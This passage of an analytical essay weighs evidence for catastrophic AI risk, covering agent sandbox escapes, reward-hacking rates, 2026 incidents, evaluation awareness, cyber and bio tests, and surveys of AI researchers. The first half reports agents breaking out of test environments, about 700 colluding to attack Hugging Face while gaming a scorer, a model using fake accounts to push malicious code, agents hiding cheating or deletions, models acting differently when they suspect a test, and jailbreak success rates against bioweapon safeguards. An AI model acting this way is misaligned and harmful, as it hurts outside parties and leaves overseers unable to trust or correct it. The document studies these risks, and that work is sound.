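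The agents' instructions affected their behavior more than pressure did. Faisal reports that removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed how often agents reached outside their boundary by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave an agent broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. When Anthropic combined plain rules about the boundary with a way to report problems and an automatic check on actions, misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

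This suggests that many of the agents were interpreting their instructions too loosely. An agent determined to gain power, the kind Carlsmith's argument is about, would probably not give up because of a few extra rules in its instructions. But it might behave well for a while if it expected people to catch it misbehaving, so the result does not rule out such an agent.

The security company Gray Swan measures a more common kind of misbehavior, reward hacking, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios in which a model could cheat to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

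Cheating rates vary so much between models that a rate for "AI" in general means little. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Rates can also differ between models from the same developer, as with Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon, which came out six days apart and cheated in 18.6% and 8.0% of runs.

Dishonesty about cheating matters more for loss of control than the cheating itself, because people can correct only the problems they know about. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports on a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI. All five models cheated on computer security tasks, and most would not admit it when asked.

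*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) gives the usual reason for linking such results to catastrophe, warning of worse problems "in settings where the stakes are higher". The concern is reasonable because the same training shapes a model's behavior in both settings, but the connection is an inference. An agent would have to be able and willing to do more to disempower humanity than to delete a colleague's file, and a cheating rate doesn't measure ability or willingness at that larger scale.

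### Incidents that affected real people

In 2026 several agents also caused trouble outside their tests. In the largest known case, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

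Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

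The agents were taking a hacking test and were trying to fool the program that scored it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some agents took part in experiments that might make them fail their own task, because the results would help the other agents.

This incident is some of the best evidence so far for instrumental convergence. The agents had a narrow goal, and they gained access to another organization's computers because doing so would help them achieve it. It also supports Carlsmith's point that many systems can do harm together without any one of them seeking to dominate. It doesn't refute Thorstad's objection that an agent may pursue some power without being willing to disempower humanity permanently.

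AISI also had a serious incident while testing Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but in nine of 43 runs it went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

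Nine in 43 is about 21%, but the conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic uses for general releases. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, which allowed most testing to resume by October. Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two more escapes on the day AISI disclosed its incident. In one of the cases disclosed that day, an agent broke into a real website.

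Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases and found four, which it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each, Claude gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems during a hacking exercise. The instructions said the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

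Such incidents are hard to find. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. The review missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other case as severe.

Claude had no comparable opportunity in most of the 481 million transcripts, so the four cases found among them don't provide a useful estimate of the risk. Anthropic also reports that Claude worked alone in all four incidents and never tried to hide evidence, unlike some agents in the other incidents. It considers such behavior unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. This is plausible, but Anthropic has an interest in the answer and used its own model for much of the checking.

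The incidents led Anthropic to raise its official rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in August 2026, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said the disclosures had made it less certain.

These incidents resemble the "warning shots" that Carlsmith expects. They are direct evidence that agents sometimes take harmful, unauthorized actions and can cooperate in doing so. But people discovered these actions and changed the systems involved. An existential catastrophe would require AI systems to keep power while people tried to take it back, and none of these incidents shows agents doing that for long or on a large scale. That part of the argument still depends on predictions about more capable systems.

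### When a model suspects a test

Good behavior in a test is less reassuring if the model detects that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would, so evaluators need to measure the effect of suspicion as well as how common it is. In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation cases, evaluators will see misbehavior in about 1.4% of them. In ordinary use, if it never suspected a test, the rate would be 10%. If suspicion didn't affect its behavior, the two rates would be the same however often it suspected a test.

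Evidence on how evaluation awareness affects a model's behavior is limited. Anthropic uses tools that examine a model's internal activity for signs that it treats a situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts from one set of tests, these signs were connected to a choice the model made. The figure for the slightly older Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

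In an earlier, more direct experiment, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to suspicion in Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026. The blogger akulakov reports that the model then became slightly but consistently more deceptive and more willing to help with misuse. This suggests that tests can make a model look safer than it is, though suppressing those signals may have had other effects too.

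A model that suspects it is being tested could also behave worse. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude had been told that everything was simulated, and a model that believes this may attack a computer it would otherwise leave alone. Some test results may therefore exaggerate the danger.

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models since Mythos 5 behave better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being evaluated. Both explanations could be partly true. The sandbox results are good news about loss of control if training explains most of the improvement, but if detection does, they mainly show that the test has become less useful.

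More realistic tests may help settle this. AISI has built tests based on tasks from real deployments, and models could not reliably distinguish the tests from real deployments. It looked for research sabotage (deliberate damage to the work) by three older Claude models and found none. However, models could recognize some of the scenarios designed to test safety. AISI also cautions that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success, and this method might miss that.

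### Cyberattacks

The evidence that AI can help with cyberattacks is strong. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, which led some people to ask whether the company was exaggerating. Ho (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, written for the research organization Epoch AI. Ho found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

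A jump in a model's ability to exploit software flaws is more worrying than the same jump in its ability to find them, at least if attackers have access to the model. Someone who finds a flaw can report it to the software's maker, who can then fix it. An attacker has to turn the flaw into a working attack and use it before the maker fixes it.

Later models are better at finding software flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports an Anthropic test on 1,829 flaws that were already public. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. The models may have read about some of these flaws during training. A security firm's results partly avoid this problem. Every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found.

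AI helps defenders too. Mozilla has used several Claude models to look for flaws in its Firefox browser. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that each round had left fewer and subtler flaws to find. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1. Whether AI favors attackers or defenders overall probably depends on how quickly people install the fixes, and places such as hospitals and power stations are slow to install them.

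None of these figures measures deaths or lasting damage. Inferring an existential catastrophe from them requires assuming that attackers could disable systems that billions of people depend on, that defenders couldn't restore them in time, and that the survivors could never recover. The Hugging Face attack shows that agents can break into a real organization, which makes the first assumption somewhat more plausible. The other two have almost no experimental support. A cyberattack might also help start a nuclear war, but a model's score at finding browser flaws is very little evidence of how likely that is.

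### Biological weapons

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the most useful experiment on biological misuse, a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. The novices attempted laboratory tasks modeled on the steps needed to produce a virus.

AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. With numbers this small, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but even this difference could have been due to chance. When the tasks were pooled, the best estimate was that AI made success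 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62.

The trial is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 by having expert teams use it on difficult scientific problems, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In a scenario involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in the 16 hours available without the model. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it. Their estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.

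These are opinions about what would have happened without AI, so they are less reliable than a controlled trial. They also concern experts, who can recognize the model's mistakes. Anthropic found frequent failures of judgment, and graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model does not reach the next threshold for biological danger, but doubts that this kind of exercise would show when a model had reached it.

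Gray Swan tests how often attackers can get around the safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. For biological weapons, a single attempt succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had an independent 2.9% chance, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 24 attempts. In practice attempts are not independent, since a method that fails once may keep failing, and a developer may notice the attacker and close the account. An attacker who gets past the safeguards may still not get correct and useful instructions.

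The attacker would still have to make the pathogen, keep it working outside the laboratory, and release it so that it spread widely. A pandemic that killed millions would count as a catastrophe under the definitions with the lowest thresholds. Extinction would require the pathogen or some further attack to reach even isolated communities, which the RAND team could neither demonstrate nor rule out. The experiments cover only the first stages of this process, and they are much more relevant to the risk of a terrible pandemic than to the risk of extinction.

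### Power concentration and gradual disempowerment

Evidence about a seizure of power and gradual disempowerment is mostly indirect. Gray Swan measures catastrophic risks in four areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Neither threat has its own area.

Safety tests reveal little about coups or gradual disempowerment, partly because most tests examine one AI system at a time. A test can show whether a model obeys its instructions, but a coup depends on who gives the instructions and who could stop that person. A model that never cheated or left its sandbox could still serve a dictator well. Gradual disempowerment is even harder to detect this way, because it may happen while every system does what its owner wants. To test it directly, researchers would need to watch societies replace people with AI over many years and compare them with similar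 societies that did not.

Researchers have measured some of the conditions that might lead to these outcomes. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI has sped up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If AI improves AI research, a company with a small lead might extend it, which would give the people who run the company more power. But if rivals speed up by the same amount, the lead may not grow much. A company with the best AI would also still have to turn that advantage into control over a state and its armed forces.

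People are also starting to depend on AI to supervise AI. AISI describes using one advanced agent to monitor another as typical. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude 9.2 million transcripts to search for incidents, more than any team could have read carefully. This is a small case of people handing over a task that helps keep them in control. It isn't yet disempowerment, because Anthropic's staff chose what to look for and what to do about the results.

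Researchers could measure some of the intermediate steps. They could test whether models refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power, and whether that refusal survives when the model's owner tries to remove it. They could also study how often officials reject an AI system's advice when it is wrong, or whether governments that rely less on workers' taxes respond less to what voters want. Such studies might show that people were losing influence, but no test of an AI model can settle whether the loss would be permanent, because that is a judgment about politics and institutions.

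## Surveys of AI researchers

Tests of current models can't show how likely a permanent catastrophe is, so the debate relies largely on expert opinion. Two large surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the typical respondent gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly bad. In a 2024 survey by University College London (UCL), only about 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI.

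The results are compatible, mostly because the surveys asked different questions. Neither survey identifies the threat that researchers consider most likely to lead to an existential catastrophe.

### What the 2023 survey found

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run its survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, it contacted everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. The 2,778 respondents answered in October 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the questions and many of the answers, but the full results did not appear in a journal until October 2025, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

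One question, given to 1,345 people, was how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The options were no concern, a little, substantial or extreme. The table lists the scenarios by how many people chose "extreme".

| Order | Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| 2 | AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
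| 3 | Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | 73% |
| 4 | AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| 5 | AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| 6 | Biased AI systems make unjust situations worse | Over 30% |
| 7 | A powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | Over 30% |
| 8 | People spend less time with one another because of AI | Over 30% |
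| 9 | Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
| 10 | AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce the human role in decisions | Over 30% |
| 11 | Near-full automation makes it hard for people to find meaning in life | Over 30% |

The two scenarios closest to loss of control came seventh and tenth. Concern ratings don't rank scenarios by danger, partly because there are only four possible answers, and "extreme" is the highest for both fake videos and the end of humanity. Someone nearly certain that AI will spread false information, and who sees a 5% chance of an AI takeover, could reasonably choose "extreme" for false information and "a little" for a takeover.

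The thirty-year limit may also have lowered concern about loss of control. Respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Many of them may therefore have expected the most dangerous systems to arrive late in the period or after it.

Researchers also had doubts about one premise of the argument about misaligned agents. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median respondent considered less likely than not.

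AI Impacts worded its extinction question in three ways and randomly assigned each respondent one version. In the table, "the outcome" means human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

| What the question asked | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely are AI advances to cause the outcome? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| How likely is human inability to control advanced AI to cause the outcome? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
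| How likely are AI advances to cause the outcome within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

These medians are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet its median is twice as high. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the whole survey "full of contradictions". Different people answered each version of the question, so no respondent gave inconsistent answers to them. A likely explanation is a framing effect, in which naming a cause makes the disaster easier to imagine. The difference between 5% and 10% is therefore weak evidence of how much of the risk comes from loss of control.

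Nearly all respondents also answered a more general question, in which they had to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task and divide 100% among five possible outcomes for humanity. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, but the mean was lower, at 9%, possibly because the five probabilities had to add up to 100%.

Of the researchers surveyed, 68% thought good results were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave an extremely bad result at least a 5% chance.

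Of those asked, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. This included 34% who wanted much more. A separate survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found 68%. But both surveys defined safety research broadly. AI Impacts' examples ranged from existential risk to making AI systems easier to understand, so a respondent who cared only about today's unreliable software could have agreed. Respondents could also want more safety research without thinking that its neglect is a main cause of the danger.

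### What the UCL survey found

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the UCL survey. The team invited 99,516 authors of AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024, and analyzed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

The 3,718 answers were sorted into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control (4.0%), regulation (4.0%), power concentration (3.9%), existential risk (3.4%) and disempowerment (1.0%) were less common.

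O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology and worry about how people use it. Other answers support this conclusion, with 87% of respondents saying that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or that the two are balanced, and only 9% saying that the risks are greater.

### How both results can be true

The low figure for existential risk seems less surprising when compared with the figures for other worries. This table matches some of the 2023 scenarios with the closest UCL categories.

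| Worry | Substantial or extreme concern (2023 survey) | Share of open answers (UCL survey) |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 86% | 8.8% |
| Manipulation of opinion | 79% | 1.9% |
| Dangerous groups making powerful tools | 73% | 10.6% (all malicious use) |
| Inequality | 71% | 3.8% |
| Economic powerlessness from automation | 47% | 7.1% (all effects on jobs) |

In 2023, 79% of researchers thought that the manipulation of public opinion deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 1.9% of the open answers in the UCL survey mentioned manipulation. When people are asked for their greatest worry, they name one, or perhaps two or three, so almost every worry gets a small share. The 1.9% share therefore doesn't show that researchers are unconcerned about manipulation, and the 3.4% share for existential risk doesn't show that the other 96.6% dismiss it.

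The UCL survey found a similar contrast within a single group of people. When another question let respondents select several possible harms from a list, disinformation was among the three most popular choices, but fewer than one in ten of the open answers were about it.

Suppose 100 researchers all think that AI has a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and are nearly sure that it will spread lies, eliminate jobs and help criminals. Their median estimate of existential risk is 5%, but when asked what worries them most, all 100 may name a harm they expect to see soon instead of an existential catastrophe.

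The 5% figure does not show that researchers spend much time worrying about extinction, since people will answer a survey question about a subject they would never have raised themselves. In the 2023 survey, only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs.

The two surveys sampled different groups, so part of the gap may reflect a real difference between them. UCL's broader sample included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. But even with identical groups, the two questions could easily have produced these results.

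### How the coding affects the 3%

The UCL categories mix outcomes (existential risk), threats (malicious use) and drivers (the profit motive, 3.2%). An answer about terrorists using AI to end humanity could fit under both existential risk and malicious use, depending on its wording. O'Donovan and colleagues illustrate the environment category with an answer about AI's carbon footprint worsening global warming "to the point society fails".

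The ranking also depends on how finely the coders divided each subject. Existential risk and alignment together account for up to 7.4% of answers, about the same as jobs. Adding the categories for advanced AI, general safety fears and disempowerment brings the total to at most 12%, more than malicious use. The true total is probably lower, because some answers belong to several of these categories, and many concerns about alignment have nothing to do with extinction.

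Other worries also grow when combined. For example, nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. So worries related to existential risk remain a minority under any reasonable grouping, but the absence of existential risk from the top ten has little significance.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories and that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about controlling future AI. Karanam also found that people who wrote about misuse seldom said who would misuse AI or how. The published example for "misuse", defined as incorrect or inappropriate use, is an answer about AI falling into "the wrong hands", which could just as well describe malicious use.

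The 4% for regulation covers concerns about too little regulation, too much regulation and badly designed rules, so it can't be read as the share of researchers who are most worried about weak regulation. The category's published example is a complaint about policy driven by hype.

### Who chose to answer

Each team has criticized the other's methods. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace compares the 2023 survey's response rate of 15% with 4% for UCL, although O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The UCL figures differ because 7.6% of the people invited started the survey, 5.3% finished it and 4.3% were included in the analysis. AI Impacts' 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question, and 14% reached the end. The 2023 survey had a higher response rate by any of these measures, probably in part because it offered people $50 to take part, while UCL offered nothing.

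Grace also objects that UCL excluded a fifth of completed surveys and wasn't transparent about how it chose whom to invite. AI Impacts published these criticisms in October 2025, and UCL's March 2026 paper answers some of them. It lists the subject areas and dates the team used to select authors, and explains that the analysis includes only completed surveys from people who ticked a consent box. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond.

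A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who answer have different views from those who don't. Critics of the 2023 survey suspect that people alarmed about AI were keener to take part. Grace gives several reasons to doubt that this had much effect:

- The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.
- About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped those questions had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%.
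- Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

The last reason is the most convincing, because someone who has barely considered the subject is unlikely to fill in a survey to promote a view about it. A survey of a self-selected audience shows how much strong selection can affect the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers that people attending an event at Harvard University gave to a slightly altered version of the extinction question. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range. This is only roughly comparable to the 2023 survey, because the audience chose from ranges instead of writing a number and answered more than two years later. Still, if worried people had dominated the 2023 survey, its median would probably have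 been much higher than 5%.

Some researchers did decline to take part because of their opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and chose not to answer them. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, suspected that the survey attracted junior people with less email to deal with. She also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

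Mitchell seems to be right that senior researchers were less likely to respond. AI Impacts found that authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. Of those who did respond, 59% gave extremely bad results a chance of at least 5%, compared with 58% of all respondents. The figure was 48% among people who had worked in their field for twenty years or more. Better representation of senior researchers might reduce the estimate a little, but many of them also see a substantial risk.

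Grace's best defense is that people who have hardly thought about the subject give the same median as everyone else, but if so, many of the answers are first impressions. That makes the survey better evidence of what researchers believe than of how large the risk is. Grace largely accepts this and calls the forecasts rough estimates. The forecasts are still useful evidence against the claim that nobody who works in AI takes the risk seriously.

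### Whether the questions shaped the answers

Dietterich mainly objected to the framing. He said many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected that some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. The general question about results for humanity included this assumption, but the three extinction questions did not, and their medians were at least as high. The assumption is therefore unlikely to explain the 5%.

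Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. This makes the results hard to use for ranking threats, since a respondent who answers 5% may be thinking of a misaligned AI system, an engineered virus or a nuclear war, and readers can't tell which. Even the wording that mentions loss of control leaves out how AI would get out of control and what it would do next.

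The outcome is also vague. Grace acknowledges that the questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, and extinction may account for only a small part of the probability. Some respondents wrote comments about other disasters. Headlines about researchers seeing a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstate the survey's findings.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue more broadly that AI Impacts treats researchers as if their expertise let them predict the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Expertise in building AI doesn't make someone a good forecaster, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also says. But the survey did show that researchers' views vary widely, and this variety is hidden mainly when people quote only the median. A quarter of the answers to the main extinction question were probably close to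 zero, since the median was 5% and the middle half of answers spanned 19 percentage points. One in ten respondents to the general question gave an extremely bad result at least a 25% chance.

Respondents may also write "5%" when they mean something far smaller. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a study in which seeing the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, made college graduates' estimates nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that someone who means a tiny probability would more naturally write 0% or 1%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or slightly higher numbers, although they had presumably come across other rare risks. These are good reasons to doubt that the typical AI researcher means one in a million. A direct test would be to show AI researchers the same examples and see how far their answers fell.

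Critics also point out that AI Impacts has received funding from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has made AI risk one of its priorities. Grace replies that the team spent about $100,000 on paying respondents in order to reduce bias, which would make little sense if the funders wanted a biased result.

Surveys by other teams provide a better check than arguments about motives. In 2019, a different group asked 524 researchers a similar question about AI's effects on humanity, and the median probability they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, while 64% disagreed. Concern about catastrophe therefore also appears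 outside AI Impacts' surveys, but the typical estimate depends on who runs the survey, whom they ask and how they word the question.

### Whether knowing about AI safety predicts concern

The answers vary so widely that many researchers must be badly wrong, and one possible reason is that some know less about the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts to find out why they disagree. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

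Field found that many experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. According to a summary in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), differences in exposure to these ideas explain part of the disagreement. Experts also fell into two camps. One saw AI as a controllable tool and thought the risk was low, while the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent and thought the risk was high.

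Understanding the arguments may make researchers worry more, but the link could also run the other way, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Researchers who find the arguments unconvincing may stop reading before they learn much of the vocabulary. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations. An experiment could do so by teaching the ideas to a randomly chosen group of researchers and comparing their later estimates with those of researchers who weren't taught them.

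In the 2023 survey, 55% of AI researchers said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. They may have had the general public in mind, but their answer shows how easily people who worry about these risks and people who don't can attribute each other's views to a lack of knowledge.

The UCL survey suggests that researchers' worries also depend on what they expect from the technology. About half of its respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The survey didn't define the term, but it usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Around 5% of those who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Those who didn't consider it inevitable were more likely to worry about hype,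 at 10% compared with 2%. Some of the disagreement about existential risk is therefore probably about how capable AI will become, and new evidence about AI's abilities could change people's minds even if they learned nothing new about safety.

### How far the answers are out of date

Both surveys predate most of the recent progress in AI, and researchers' expectations can change quickly. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which they saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Their median estimates of the chance of extinction stayed at 5% and 10% for the two question wordings used in both years, so expecting powerful AI sooner did not necessarily make researchers more pessimistic.

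AI Impacts has since released the 2024 round of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". That round is already two years old.

Support among AI researchers for slowing AI development may have grown. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ, and "stopping" wasn't an option in 2023, so the figures don't measure the size of any change,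 but the 2023 answers may no longer reflect what researchers think.

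## A panel of 272 experts rates 24 risks

In a Delphi study that ran from September to November 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts how much harm each of 24 risks was likely to do over the following five years. The two large surveys of AI researchers didn't include this question. On average, the experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and weapons and cyberattacks that use AI a 21.0% chance.

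These numbers look far more alarming than AI researchers' median of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, but they also cover much less severe outcomes. The study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage, so a disaster could qualify without killing anyone.

### Where the 24 risks come from

The 24 risks are categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that combines existing lists of AI risks. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) describes 1,725 risks from 74 lists. The database's first version had 777 risks from 43 lists, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

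The repository classifies risks by cause and by subject. The classification by cause is based on whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether they do so on purpose, and whether they do so before or after the system's release. Saeri and colleagues used the classification by subject, which has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
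| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities in AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of consensus reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and influence; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralization; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
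| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Misalignment; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

Some of these categories are broader or narrower than their names suggest. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, hacking, weapons design and self-proliferation (an AI system spreading copies of itself), whether the harm comes from malicious people, a misaligned system or a malfunction. "False information" covers only falsehoods that AI spreads inadvertently, since deliberate propaganda belongs under disinformation. "Power centralization" includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert who expects a few companies to become very rich could rate it highly without expecting any group to gain lasting dominance.

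### How the experts rated them

To take part, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The team found them through its own database, recommendations from other experts, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. They came from 37 countries, but 79% of those whose region is known were from North America or Europe. Only nine worked for companies that develop the most advanced AI.

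The first round took place in September, and experts could revise their ratings in October and November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The scale described each level for ten areas of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Damage to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
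| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
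| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global collapse of democracy, or authoritarian rule that becomes permanent |

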